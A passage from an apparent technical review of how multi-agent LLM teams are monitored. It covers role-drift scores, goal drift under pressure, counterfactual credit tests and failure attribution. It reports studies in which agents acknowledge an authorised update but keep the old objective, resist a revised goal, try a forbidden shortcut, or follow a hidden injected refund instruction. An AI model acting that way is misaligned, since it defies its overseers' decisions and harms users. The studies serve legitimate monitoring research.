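When the agents follow their assignments, two of the four combinations occur, and each contributes 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.25) = 0.5 bits. After a complete swap, the other two combinations contribute the same amount, so the score doesn't depend on which agent has which task. As Ada and Ben exchange more of their work, the score falls from 1 to 0 when they share the work equally, then climbs back to 1 when both have abandoned their assigned roles.

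A sudden swap would lower the measure only while the window contained interactions from both before and after the swap. Because the measure has a small weight, this could lower the whole index by at most 0.083. Other measures might also change, for example if Ada and Ben use different tools and the monitor records each agent's tools separately.

Comparing the full table of shares with the reference table would reveal the swap. Half the sum of the absolute differences between the first and last rows is 1, the largest possible value. But the comparison would not show whether the swap matters. If Ada and Ben run the same model with the same tools, the swap may be harmless. If only Ben has permission to approve answers, Ada's approvals are a breach. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what each role permits.

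### Comparing messages with a role contract

A role contract provides that information. It also lets a monitor catch an agent that has been out of role from the start, because the contract does not depend on the agent's past behaviour. In Agent Trajectory Control (ATC), Maliha and colleagues score each message against the sending agent's contract before the message enters the team's conversation.

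An encoder turns the message and its context into a vector z of length 1. Each role corresponds to a set of directions in the same space, which the researchers derive from a description of the role and examples of suitable behaviour. The score, called role-drift energy, has four terms:

E = 1.00 D_out + 1.00 D_leak + 0.50 D_ling + 0.75 D_logic

D_out is the squared length of the part of z outside the agent's own role, and D_leak is the squared length of the part within the other agents' roles. D_ling adds up a classifier's confidence that the message performs acts the role does not allow, such as delegating work. D_logic counts breaches of the contract's explicit requirements and prohibitions.

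Suppose checking, planning and small talk are three directions at right angles. Checking belongs to the verifier, planning belongs to the planner, and small talk belongs to no agent. If a message from the verifier has a checking component of 0.6 and a planning component of 0.8, D_out and D_leak are both 0.8² = 0.64, because the verifier has left its role and taken on the planner's. If the 0.8 is small talk instead, D_out is still 0.64 but D_leak is 0, because the verifier has left its role without taking on another agent's.

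In a pilot analysis, Maliha and colleagues labelled messages as stable or drifted using a fixed rubric and compared their average scores.

| Term | Stable messages | Drifted messages |
|---|---|---|
| Outside own role (D_out) | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Inside other roles (D_leak) | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| Speech acts not allowed (D_ling) | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Contract breaches (D_logic) | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Total energy (E) | 0.36 | 1.47 |

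The first two terms had a correlation of 0.76, which the researchers take as a sign that agents tend to drift towards one another's roles. Geometry may explain part of the correlation, because the more of the space the other roles cover, the harder it is for a message to leave its own role without entering another.

The averages are far apart, but they do not show how many stable messages score high or how many drifted ones score low, so we cannot calculate a false-alarm rate from them. The number of messages flagged also depends heavily on the threshold. In one test, ATC rewrote only messages whose energy exceeded a threshold, and raising it from 0.20 to 0.50 cut the share rewritten from 72.6 to 24.7 per cent.

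With ATC rewriting every message, a team of twelve agents from at least five model families achieved 76.4 per cent task success on simulated office workflows, compared with 66.8 per cent for the best alternative, a fixed workflow. An automated judge found 93.5 per cent of messages consistent with their roles, up from 78.2 per cent. Some of the improvement in task success could come from giving agents a second draft. But when the researchers kept the rewriting and removed only the penalty for entering other roles, success fell to 71.3 per cent, so discouraging agents from doing one another's jobs seems to have helped. The workflows included permissions and approval decisions, which make role boundaries unusually important.

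The contract can also lead the monitor to mistake legitimate behaviour for drift, because roles overlap. A verifier, for example, may need to reason about a plan or ask for clarification just as a planner does. Maliha and colleagues checked 100 messages with legitimate overlap and reported harmful corrections in 5.6 per cent of cases. Quadrupling the penalty used to keep the agents distinct raised this to 18.4 per cent and reduced the share of useful content that survived from 94.3 to 82.1 per cent. (Neither error rate corresponds to a whole number of messages out of 100, so they may be averages over several runs.)

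### Separating role, task and state

An agent can keep to its role while working on the wrong task, or work on the right task with outdated information. In *Drift No More*, Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues (2026), some of whom also worked on ATC, tried to measure these failures separately inside the model. Their method, ATLAS, compares hidden states, the internal numbers a language model computes as it writes, with three references called anchors: one for the active task, one for the agent's role and one for the current state of the shared work.

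The researchers analysed 14,832 messages from 200 conversations among ten agents running the same 8-billion-parameter model. Language models labelled each message as coherent or drifted, and a human check of 200 messages confirmed 89.5 per cent of their labels. Alignment with the anchors averaged about 0.80 in coherent messages and 0.43 in drifted ones. The drop was nearly the same for all three anchors, and the correlations between them ranged from 0.72 to 0.78.

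Pramanik and colleagues conclude that the three failures share a cause. A drop in role alignment is therefore poor evidence that the role in particular has failed, since the other two measures usually drop as well. The labels did not separate the three kinds of drift either, so the experiment could not show what pure role drift looks like. If the correlations were calculated across coherent and drifted messages together, much of their strength could also come from the large gap between those two groups.

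ATLAS also uses the anchors to adjust the hidden states during writing. On a test of long-term memory, a team with the full method scored 54.1 per cent, and one without the adjustment scored 52.1. When the researchers kept the adjustment but froze the state anchor at its starting point, the score fell to 48.9, so adjusting towards an outdated reference was worse than not adjusting at all.

Updating the anchor carries a different risk. After each message, ATLAS gives old state information less weight and adds whatever is sufficiently new in the agent's own adjusted hidden state. A mistake can be as new as a legitimate decision, so a drifted message could become part of the reference for later ones. Like Role Anchor, ATLAS also needs access to the model's internals.

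### Stable behaviour and superseded goals

A baseline of past behaviour also becomes outdated when the designer changes the objective. It can then wrongly flag an agent that adapts to the new objective and miss one that still pursues the old objective.

| | Agent behaves as before | Agent changes its behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **Objective unchanged** | No alarm | Alarm, which may be justified |
| **Objective revised** | No alarm, although the goal is out of date | Alarm, although the agent may have adapted correctly |

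*When the Plan Changes* (Kim, Agichtein and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a simulated world. In one example, two agents are repairing a water network when an authorised update tells the team to deliver bottled water instead. The first agent replies "Understood" but carries on with the repair. The second also carries on, because it has lost communication and never receives the update. Both agents behave the same way, and their behaviour is stable by the standard of the old objective. They need different fixes, however, because the first has to act on an update it already has and the second has to be reconnected.

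To tell these cases apart, the simulation records the authorised objective, each agent's local plan, and whether the agent has received, acknowledged, adopted and acted on the update. The researchers constructed three event histories. In each, the team failed and completed no required task, and one agent acknowledged the update. In the first, that agent continued the old work. In the second, an uninformed teammate continued it. In the third, an agent attempted a forbidden shortcut and the simulator blocked it. A report that listed only completed tasks and acknowledgements would be identical for all three.

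Kim and colleagues then ran 180 episodes with scripted agents that had known faults. Agents that acknowledged updates but never adopted them did obsolete work 89 times after receiving the new objective. When agents adopted updates but did not pass them on, their teammates did obsolete work 375 times because they did not know about the change. These counts show that the measures detect built-in faults, but they do not show how often language models have those faults.

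Trials with a language model were less informative. In three runs with a revised objective, agents running a 4-billion-parameter model did obsolete work 12 times after receiving the update, and none adopted the new plan. But the same model also failed in all three runs where nothing changed, so it may have been unable to do the task. In another test, the researchers told it to acknowledge an update, adopt it and forward it to a teammate, and it acknowledged the update three times.

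Even a monitor that knows about the new objective can judge agents too early. One scripted policy succeeded in 24 of 36 cases when it had 18 time steps, and in 34 of 36 cases when it had 36 time steps. Its agents needed time to pass on the message and finish the work, so some apparent failures to adapt were delays. The monitor also can't reset its baseline whenever someone announces a new objective, because the announcement may be false. Scripted agents that trusted every announcement adopted an unauthorised objective 18 times.

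### Measuring goal drift in single agents

Single-agent experiments avoid some of these problems because the researchers decide in advance which actions serve the goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had a language model manage a stock portfolio. The prompt set one goal, such as minimising carbon emissions, while simulated news and emails encouraged the model to pursue another, such as maximising profit. Each stock served only one of the two goals.

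Their baseline was a separate run in which the same agent had the same goal but faced no pressure. If the agent put 80 per cent of its available budget into the right stocks in the baseline run and 60 per cent under pressure, its drift score was 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Because the goal is the same in both runs, this isolates the effect of the pressure better than comparing the agent with its own past. But an agent that put only 60 per cent into the right stocks in both runs would score 0, even though it served its goal poorly.

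Four models from 2024 all drifted. When the prompt only stated a goal of maximising profit, their scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. When the goal was emissions, they ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Telling the agents to pursue only the assigned goal and ignore the other one reduced drift considerably.

The researchers also measured drift through inaction. In some runs, the agent first pursued profit as a temporary step and then had to return to minimising emissions. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, bought the right stocks after the switch but often failed to sell the old ones. A baseline that recorded only purchases would have missed the failure to sell.

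To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the record of the temporary phase with filler of the same length, and most models drifted much less. When they instead replaced the agent's earlier responses with meaningless sentences, drift increased with the number of examples. This suggests that agents were continuing a pattern in the conversation rather than losing track of a distant instruction, although most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant. If this explanation is right, a long record of consistent behaviour could make it harder for an agent to adopt a new goal.

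The researchers advised against using their test to compare future models because it was already too easy for the best one. The results in *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) support this advice. Later models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed almost no drift over 30 steps under the same kind of pressure.

Some of the models had more trouble changing goals. Menon and colleagues had each model maximise profit for 15 steps, then edited its system prompt to make the goal minimising emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profit, so they would have scored highly on an index of stability despite not adopting the new goal. The GPT and Gemini models usually switched, as did the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons at length before acting.

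Asking an agent about its goal cannot dependably replace watching what it does. In the 2025 experiments, the models that drifted most were also the most likely to state the wrong goal when asked. In the later experiments, several models identified the right goal but did not fully carry it out. Some, for instance, put new money into the right stocks but kept their old holdings. In at least one case, the apparent drift was partly an error in the prompt's design. GPT-5-mini drifted when its instructions did not explicitly say that it had to use the whole budget, including existing holdings, and consistently followed the goal once they did.

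Menon and colleagues also had newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. Several models that had resisted pressure on their own continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. The effect depends on the task, and was much weaker in a simulated emergency room where agents had to put a queue of patients in order. Agents in teams often hand work to one another like this. If a monitor starts a new baseline at the handover, it will treat any drift the new agent has inherited as normal.

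## What do counterfactual tests reveal about an agent's contribution?

Counterfactual ablation measures contribution by removing or replacing one agent, role or action and observing how the outcome changes. This test is needed because an agent can depart from its behavioural baseline without affecting the team's results, or match the baseline while contributing nothing. The result depends heavily on what the tester substitutes for the part removed.

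### Replacing an agent with a default

The simplest measure is the difference reward, which Amato traces to work by David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer. If z describes what all the agents did and G(z) is the team's outcome, agent i's difference reward is

Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ, cᵢ)

where z₋ᵢ is what the other agents did and cᵢ is a fixed default that replaces agent i. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, call their version "wonderful life utility", because it compares the world with one in which the agent never existed. They use zero as the default, and it doesn't matter whether the agent could really have behaved that way.

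This measure was designed as a training reward. Agent i cannot influence the second term, so anything it does to raise Dᵢ raises G by the same amount. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* (1999) calls a system factored if agents' private rewards agree with the team's outcome in this way. When agents react to one another, the default must also replace everything that agent i's behaviour later affects, or the guarantee may fail. A difference reward would help with free-riding because, if the default is silence, an agent that sends blank messages earns zero however well its teammates do.

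The choice of default can greatly change the result. Suppose the solver in the mathematics team is right on 80 per cent of problems, and the team with its reviewer gets 85 per cent right. The reviewer contributes 0.05 compared with a default that approves everything, and 0.85 compared with one that refuses everything, which means the team never gives an answer. Compared with another equally good reviewer, it contributes nothing. All three figures are correct, but only the first measures the value of the reviewer's checking.

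Foerster and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, avoid choosing a default by hand. Their method, COMA, compares an agent's action with the agent's own average behaviour in the same situation, while the other agents' actions stay the same:

Aᵢ(h, a) = Q(h, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′ᵢ | hᵢ) Q(h, (a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ))

Q is the team's expected future reward, which a central network estimates during training. The sum runs over every action a′ᵢ that agent i could have taken, and the result is the advantage of the action it took. Foerster and colleagues found that COMA learned faster and reached better final performance than comparable methods in small StarCraft battles.

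Suppose the solver has written a wrong answer. The team's expected reward is 0.6 if the reviewer sends the answer back and 0 if the reviewer approves it. A reviewer that sends back such answers nine times in ten has an average of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so sending the answer back has an advantage of only 0.06 and approving it has an advantage of −0.54. The advantages add up to zero when weighted by how often the reviewer takes each action, as they do for every agent. COMA is useful for training because it shows which actions are better than the agent's average, but it can't measure the agent's overall contribution.

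### Two reviewers and one error

Removing one agent at a time can also mislead. Suppose two reviewers, A and B, check the same answer, and catching its error is worth 1. The table shows what the team loses under three arrangements.

| What it takes to catch the error | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both | Shapley values of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either reviewer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
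| Both reviewers together | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Reviewer A (B never catches it) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 |

In the first row, removing either reviewer does not reduce the team's value, so both look useless, although the team needs one of them. In the second row, each reviewer seems responsible for the entire value, so their contributions add up to 2. *The Shapley Value* (Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham) uses a similar case to show why a group cannot simply pay every member its marginal contribution.

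The Shapley value solves this by averaging. Imagine that the agents join the team one at a time in a random order, and that each receives credit for the change in value when it joins. An agent's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of agents, v(S) is the value a group S can produce, and the sum covers every group S that doesn't include agent i. When either reviewer is enough, the first to join gets 1 and the second gets 0, so each averages 0.5. The shares always add up to the team's total value. Interchangeable agents get equal shares, and an agent that never adds anything gets zero.

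Reviewer B matters most when looking for drift. Removing B doesn't hurt the team's performance in the first or third row, but B is a working backup in the first and may have started approving everything in the third. The Shapley value distinguishes these two cases. It doesn't distinguish the first row from the second, although only the first team can still work after losing a reviewer. The full set of removals contains more information than the Shapley values, but the number of possible groups grows from 8 for a team of three to 1,024 for a team of ten.

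The first row also shows a weakness of training with difference rewards. While A catches every error, B's reward is zero whether or not it checks the work, and the same is true of A while B is checking. Neither therefore has a reason to keep checking. Private rewards are guaranteed to agree with the team's outcome only when one agent changes its behaviour at a time, so the guarantee does not cover both reviewers stopping at once.

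### Removing the roles but keeping the agents

If a tester removes the planner and the team does worse, the cause could be the loss of planning or the loss of one agent's share of the computing. Yang and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by keeping all three agents and removing only the text that defined their roles. They call part of an organisation "load-bearing" if removing it reliably harms performance when the team still has the same information and number of model calls.

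In each cycle, the Planner, Executor and Reviewer spoke once, in that order, and a team had at most six cycles per problem. A run ended early if the Reviewer approved an answer and the outside evaluator found it correct. A wrong answer produced a hint for the next cycle. In the version without roles, each agent received the same instruction: "You are one of three agents collaboratively solving this problem. Continue the work." The third agent's approval still decided when the team submitted an answer.

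The researchers tested the models gemma-4, gpt-oss and Llama-3.3 on up to 1,600 competition mathematics problems. They also tested gemma-4 and gpt-oss on 574 college science problems.

Removing the roles largely eliminated the division of labour with every model, not only gemma-4. On the mathematics problems, all three agents stated their own final answer in at most 12.0 per cent of opening cycles with role prompts and at least 84.6 per cent without them. Most of the change came from the Planner. The Executor answered in both conditions because that was its job, and the Reviewer often stated an answer even with a role prompt.

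As with gemma-4, however, the other two models' first answers did not get worse: accuracy stayed almost the same for Llama-3.3 and rose by five percentage points for gpt-oss. The quality of first answers therefore did not depend on the division of labour. But the same model played all three agents, so the Planner was as capable of solving the problem as the Executor. In a team with a strong solver and a weak planner, a Planner that solved the problem itself could do more harm.

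### When an ablation removes too much

The two teams differed much more after a wrong first answer. Yang and colleagues define recovery as the share of initially failed problems that the team goes on to solve. These are the results for gemma-4 on the mathematics problems:

| Role prompts | Agents see the evaluator's feedback | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.222 |
| No | No | 0.051 |
| No | Yes | 0.609 |

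Deleting the roles also deleted the evaluator's feedback, because every role prompt had a slot for it and the generic prompt had none. Comparing only the first two conditions would therefore wrongly suggest that roles quadruple recovery. Without the feedback, the agents submitted an answer in almost every cycle but never learned that it was wrong, and in 84.5 per cent of failed runs they kept the same answer throughout. When the researchers put the feedback into the agents' shared history, the team without roles recovered far more often than the team with them.

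The missing feedback would not have shown up in the accuracy figures or the number of model calls. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend an information audit for every ablation. The researcher lists everything that each agent's prompt receives, such as tool results, verdicts and hints, and treats two conditions as matched only if their lists are identical. The main comparison by Yang and colleagues nearly meets this standard, except that the team with roles received the feedback inside role-specific instructions, while the other team saw it as a plain entry in the history.

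The hints are another possible weakness, because the evaluator could see the correct answer when it wrote them. At most 2.3 per cent of failing verdicts had a hint containing the answer word for word. Excluding the affected gemma-4 runs on the mathematics problems hardly changed the results, but the researchers did not check for partial leaks.

### Testing the Reviewer's power to refuse

The gemma-4 team with roles used feedback less than the team without roles, although both had equal access to it. On problems where its first answer was wrong, the team without roles submitted an average of 3.20 answers in total, while the team with roles submitted 1.27. The team with roles submitted nothing on 84 of the 316 problems it failed. Even in later cycles where its prompt allowed approval, the Reviewer refused 75 per cent of the time, while the third agent in the other team refused 4 per cent of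 the time.

The researchers separately tested the Reviewer's power to refuse by overriding its refusals in a forced-submission run. Recovery rose from 0.198 to 0.613, compared with 0.549 for the team without roles on the same 400 problems. Among the problems that both teams first got wrong, each team recovered seven that the other didn't, which is too few to show that the teams are equivalent.

This run closely resembles a difference reward, because it replaces one agent's decision with the default of always submitting. Compared with that default, the Reviewer's power to refuse lowered final accuracy from 0.910 to 0.818. It also saved evaluations. The forced team used about 0.64 more evaluations per problem, so the Reviewer's refusals would pay for themselves only if an evaluation cost more than about a seventh of the value of a correct answer. (This counts only the evaluator's work, not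 the agents' own model calls.)

Yang and colleagues also tested whether roles make agents worse at using the feedback they receive. They cut off each run without roles once it had received as many verdicts as the matching run with roles. Pooled recovery was 0.009 higher with roles (interval −0.014 to 0.033). This test is weak because a run that stops after one failed verdict has no chance to recover. For gemma-4, 141 of the 236 pairs tied for that reason alone. Correcting a fault in how the software recorded answers increased the advantage of roles to 0.029, which was statistically significant. These results provide no evidence that roles make agents worse at using feedback, and some evidence that roles help.

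Much of this evidence is exploratory. The main question the researchers set in advance was whether the effect of enforcing roles differs between models, and they found no significant difference. Only one of the three comparisons had enough data to detect a plausible effect. They added the team with feedback but no roles after freezing the original dataset, although they wrote down its design and main analysis before collecting the results. They decided to match verdicts after seeing the data, and ran the forced-submission test once, with one model. The main gemma-4 comparison is better supported, because a second run without roles gave a similar recovery rate of 0.586.

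### Making it impossible to leave a role

Role Anchor uses training to keep an agent responsive to its role prompt. Yang and colleagues instead tried enforcing roles through message formats. The Planner's format had no field for an answer, the Executor saw only the plan and the problem, and the Reviewer could accept or criticise an answer but not write one. Many runs failed because the model repeatedly produced invalid messages. Whether enforcement seemed to help depended on how the researchers counted those runs.

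| Model | Runs that never finished | Change in accuracy if they count as wrong | Change in accuracy if they are left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-4 | 8.0% | −0.0225 | +0.0190 |
| gpt-oss | 9.9% | −0.0050 | +0.0361 |
| Llama-3.3 | 17.0% | +0.0175 | +0.0453 |

All three gains in the last column are statistically significant, but they reflect survivorship bias because they exclude the runs that enforcement damaged most. The researchers had decided beforehand to count unfinished runs as wrong, and under that rule the only significant change is gemma-4's loss.

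An earlier attempt would have misled the researchers in the opposite direction, by making the effect of a limit on message length look like harm caused by enforcing roles. They stopped it after 121 runs because 74 per cent of the messages that the format check rejected had hit that limit. A team that communicates in ordinary prose can often cope with a message that breaks off, but a team that uses a strict format cannot.

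Enforcement also hid the shared history from the Executor. When the researchers restored it, gemma-4's accuracy rose by 0.045, mostly because more runs finished, while gpt-oss did not improve. The effect of "enforcing roles" therefore combined a clearer division of labour, less context and a greater chance of technical failure.

### Comparing a team with one agent at equal cost

A team may do better than one agent only because it uses more computing. Yang and colleagues compared their teams with single agents from an earlier dataset under the same limit on model calls. With gemma-4, the single agent scored 0.869 and the team with roles scored 0.846. With gpt-oss, the team scored slightly higher, at 0.803 to 0.790, but the difference was not significant. Each single agent made fewer than half as many calls as the team, so the amount of computing was not equal even under the same limit.

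*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) compares an optimised team of planner, executor and critic with an optimised single agent, using a 7-billion-parameter model whose weights were left unchanged. The team had the highest average score, but its lead was not statistically clear and its inference cost was 1.8 times as high. Most of the team's value came from the executor. Together, the planner and critic raised the score by 0.015 and increased the inference cost by 79 per cent.

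An ablation that ignored cost would credit the planner and critic with a small positive contribution. Their low value is not evidence of drift. Dylan and colleagues suggest that the model may be too small to play distinct roles well, and that the limit on calls may have left too few for improving each role's instructions. They describe the result as a limit under these conditions, not a judgment on teams in general.

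### Finding the cause of a single failure

The results so far are averages over many problems, but after a particular failure, a designer usually wants to know which agent made the mistake and when. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this question called Who&When. It contains 184 failures from 127 teams of language models trying to answer practical questions.

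The benchmark defines a decisive error counterfactually. An action in a failed run is a decisive error if the team would have succeeded had that action been replaced with a correct one and the later steps adjusted to the change. When a run has several decisive errors, the earliest counts as the cause. Three experts identified these errors by reading the records and judging what a correction would have changed. They spent about 84 hours and were unsure of 15 to 30 per cent of their labels.

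Choosing the earliest error affects which agent is blamed. Suppose the solver makes a mistake and the reviewer approves it. Correcting either step could have prevented the failure, but the benchmark would attribute it to the solver. If the reviewer had begun to approve everything, every such failure would still be attributed to the solver, and the reviewer's drift would go unnoticed. The definition also adjusts later actions to make them correct, so it assumes that the rest of the team would have used the correction properly.

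Zhang and colleagues asked language models to use the records to find the errors. At best, they named the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and the exact step in 14.2 per cent. Later methods do better. The table gives percentages for 58 failures of one hand-built team and 126 failures of algorithm-designed teams.

| Method | Knows the right answer | Hand-built: agent | Hand-built: step | Generated: agent | Generated: step |
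|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | No | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| One prompt with the full record | No | 48.3 | 5.2 | 59.5 | 15.9 |
| FAMAS | Yes | 62.1 | 41.4 | 55.6 | 23.8 |
| CHIEF | No | 72.4 | 29.3 | 68.8 | 45.6 |
| EMFA | No | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |

*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIEF, which divides the record into subtasks, works out what a correct result for each would look like, and traces failures backwards through the steps that fed into them. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces EMFA, which follows how an error spreads and looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. EMFA then asks a language model whether repairing each of up to four suspects would have made the run succeed. The answer is a prediction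 about a counterfactual, since nobody reruns the team.

FAMAS runs the task repeatedly and looks for statistical patterns. It is the best at finding the step in the hand-built team's long records, but it requires the correct answer. According to Wang and colleagues, it uses about 432,000 tokens per record on these records, compared with 55,000 for CHIEF.

These methods have improved a lot, but they still identify the wrong step at least half the time. Small differences between their scores mean little. For example, EMFA's lead over CHIEF on the hand-built team's steps is two records out of 58. When Liao and colleagues ran EMFA with three other language models, its score for steps in the generated teams fell from 50 to about 40 per cent.

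### Replaying a run from one step

A more direct approach is to change a step in a run and see what happens. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) proposes keeping everything before a chosen step, having the same model choose again at that point, and letting the run continue. Repeating this many times shows how often the failure would still occur.

One of Shah's examples is a customer-service agent that reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it and then issues the refund. Suppose the lookup always returns the same result, the agent decides to refund in 40 per cent of attempts, and it always issues the refund once it has decided to.

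| Step chosen again | Share of replays that end in a refund | Change from the original run |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Decide to refund | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Issue the refund | 1 | 0 |

Replaying from the lookup also gives the agent another chance to decide, so the lookup seems just as important as the decision. Shah therefore attributes the failure to the latest step with a statistically clear effect. Here that step is the decision, because the outcome no longer changes after it.

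This rule works less well when two steps cause a failure only together. In one of Shah's artificial test cases, the run failed only if two steps both went wrong. The reported total effect of 0.91 implies that each went wrong three times in ten when chosen again. Replaying from the first step prevents the failure in 91 per cent of cases, and replaying from the second prevents it in 70 per cent. Together, these effects add up to far more than the total effect. Shah's estimated Shapley values, 0.44 and 0.45, divide the responsibility almost equally between the two steps.

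Shah tested the method only on artificial cases with known causes. Shah also used simulated tools, because replaying a real refund would send real money. Language models' outputs vary between runs, even on their most predictable setting. Yang and colleagues compared two sets of runs whose prompts were identical up to the first verdict, and that verdict matched on 1,496 of 1,598 problems. A different outcome in a single replay is therefore weak evidence that the change being tested caused the difference.

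A more serious limitation for detecting drift is that having an agent choose again reveals lapses but not consistent bad behaviour. A reviewer that approves everything will approve the same mistake in every replay, so the measured effect of its step will be zero and the method will not flag it. Shah's software can also force a particular action or switch to a different model from a given step onwards. Forcing the reviewer to refuse would show that its approval mattered, although the tester must then decide what a good reviewer would have done.

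### When more than one explanation is right

People often disagree about what an agent should have done. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to examine 289 failed runs independently and mark every step they thought had contributed to the failure. All three marked the same step in only 16.2 per cent of cases where anyone had marked one. Two agreed in 27.8 per cent, and in 56.1 per cent only one expert marked the step.

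In and colleagues argue that several of these explanations can be valid at once. In one example, an expert who expects agents to start by searching the web blames one step, while an expert who would also accept starting with code blames another. They have different ideas of a correct run, so they compare the failure with different counterfactuals. The experts did not discuss their labels, though, so some disagreements may simply be errors that one expert marked and the other two missed.

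The researchers also asked language models to rank the likely causes. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the experts' combined ranking, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 for a hand-built team and 0.79 for generated teams, while random rankings scored 0.13 and 0.31. According to In and colleagues, earlier benchmarks made models look worse than they are by accepting only one answer. That is plausible, but a ranking score gives partial credit, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the 14.2 per cent for exact steps.

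A role contract could settle some of these disputes. If the contract tells an agent to search the web before writing code, skipping the search is a breach regardless of what an expert would have preferred, but the breach may not have caused the failure.

### Contribution and aim

These tests all measure how an agent or an action affects an outcome, but none directly measures what the agent is trying to achieve. The Decomposer that wrote answers into its sub-questions had left its role, but its contribution was large and positive, and replacing it with one that followed the rules would probably have lowered the team's score. The Reviewer's refusals lowered accuracy, yet nothing suggests that it wanted anything other than correct answers. Yang and colleagues think it plausible that an agent told to criticise will go looking for flaws.

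A tester can learn about an agent's aim by changing its circumstances instead of removing the agent. Suppose one reviewer checks every answer and another trusts whatever the usual solver writes. While the solver is always right, both reviewers approve everything, so neither contributes more than a default that approves everything. The tester then swaps in a solver that makes mistakes on 40 per cent of problems. If the team can repair every mistake that a reviewer catches, the first reviewer contributes 0.4 and the second still contributes nothing.

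Changing the solver exposed a difference that no ablation of the original team could have found. But the second reviewer may be trying to check the work and be unable to spot the errors. The tester could find out by giving it the same wrong answers under another solver's name. If it then catches the errors, inability doesn't explain why it missed them before.

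## Did a design choice or training noise cause the divergence?

Suppose the mathematics team finishes training and its reviewer approves whatever the solver writes. The designer may have caused this, perhaps by adding a bonus for quick approval. Or it may have happened by chance, and the same design might have produced a careful reviewer with a different seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. Removing the bonus won't help if chance was the cause, so the designer needs to find the cause before repairing the team.

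### Changing one cause at a time

An intervention isolates a cause if it changes that cause and nothing else.

| Possible cause | Intervention that isolates it | What can spoil the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping (extra reward that guides learning) | Retrain with and without the extra reward, using several seeds each time | The extra reward also changes the speed of learning |
| Unequal training data | Swap the agents' data, or give both the same data | One agent also trains for longer |
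| Different architectures or built-in heuristics | Swap them, or make them identical | The agents also differ in ability |
| Prompts | Swap the prompts and keep the models | The prompts also carry feedback or other information |
| Seed | Retrain with only the seed changed | Too few runs |
| Sampling at run time | Run the same trained team again on the same problems | Someone has updated the model or its tools |

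When two agents in a team behave differently, swapping their prompts can help identify the cause. Suppose one of two reviewers approves work carelessly. If the careless approvals move with the prompt after the swap, the prompt is responsible. If they stay with the same model, its training or architecture is a more likely cause.

If two agents are designed to be interchangeable, which one takes which role should depend on the random seed. If the same agent takes the role in every run, the design may contain a hidden asymmetry, such as a fixed speaking order. But chance alone would produce that pattern in one in 16 sets of five runs, so five runs are weak evidence of an asymmetry.

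Even a choice that looks technical can determine whether roles appear. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026), small language models played a game in which some agents must clean a river while others eat from an orchard. The agents divided these jobs when they chose moves from a fixed menu, but the division collapsed when they wrote map coordinates freely. The paper's explanation is that a short menu gives training a few clear options, so each agent's preferences can sharpen separately. A designer who changed the output format for convenience could remove the roles without changing the reward.

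### Shaping that preserves the goal

A designer can add reward without changing which policy is best, as Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed for single agents. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which expresses how promising that state seems. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

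F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The agent gains a state's potential when it arrives and gives it back when it leaves, so over a whole run nearly everything cancels:

Σₜ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = −Φ(s₀)

The remaining term depends only on the starting state s₀, which the agent can't influence, so every policy's total reward shifts by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, no other kind of change is guaranteed to preserve the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment.

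*Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) extended the result to several learners. With several learners, the usual target is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. Shaping shifts each agent's total reward by a constant, whatever the agent does, so it doesn't change which sets of policies are equilibria. This holds no matter how many agents receive the extra reward.

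A team task often has several equilibria. Agents that learn separately can settle in any of them, and the proof can't be used to predict which. Devlin and Kudenko also proved that shaping has the same effect as giving an agent different initial estimates of how good each state is. An agent with different estimates tries different actions, which changes what its teammates experience and learn.

They showed this in a small two-agent game. The first agent chooses between a safe route that earns 9 and a risky one. On the risky route, the agents earn 10 if they pick the same letter and lose 10 if they pick different letters. The researchers trained pairs of agents under four rewards, repeating each experiment 100 times.

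| Added reward | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| None | To take the risk and match, 72 per cent of the time |
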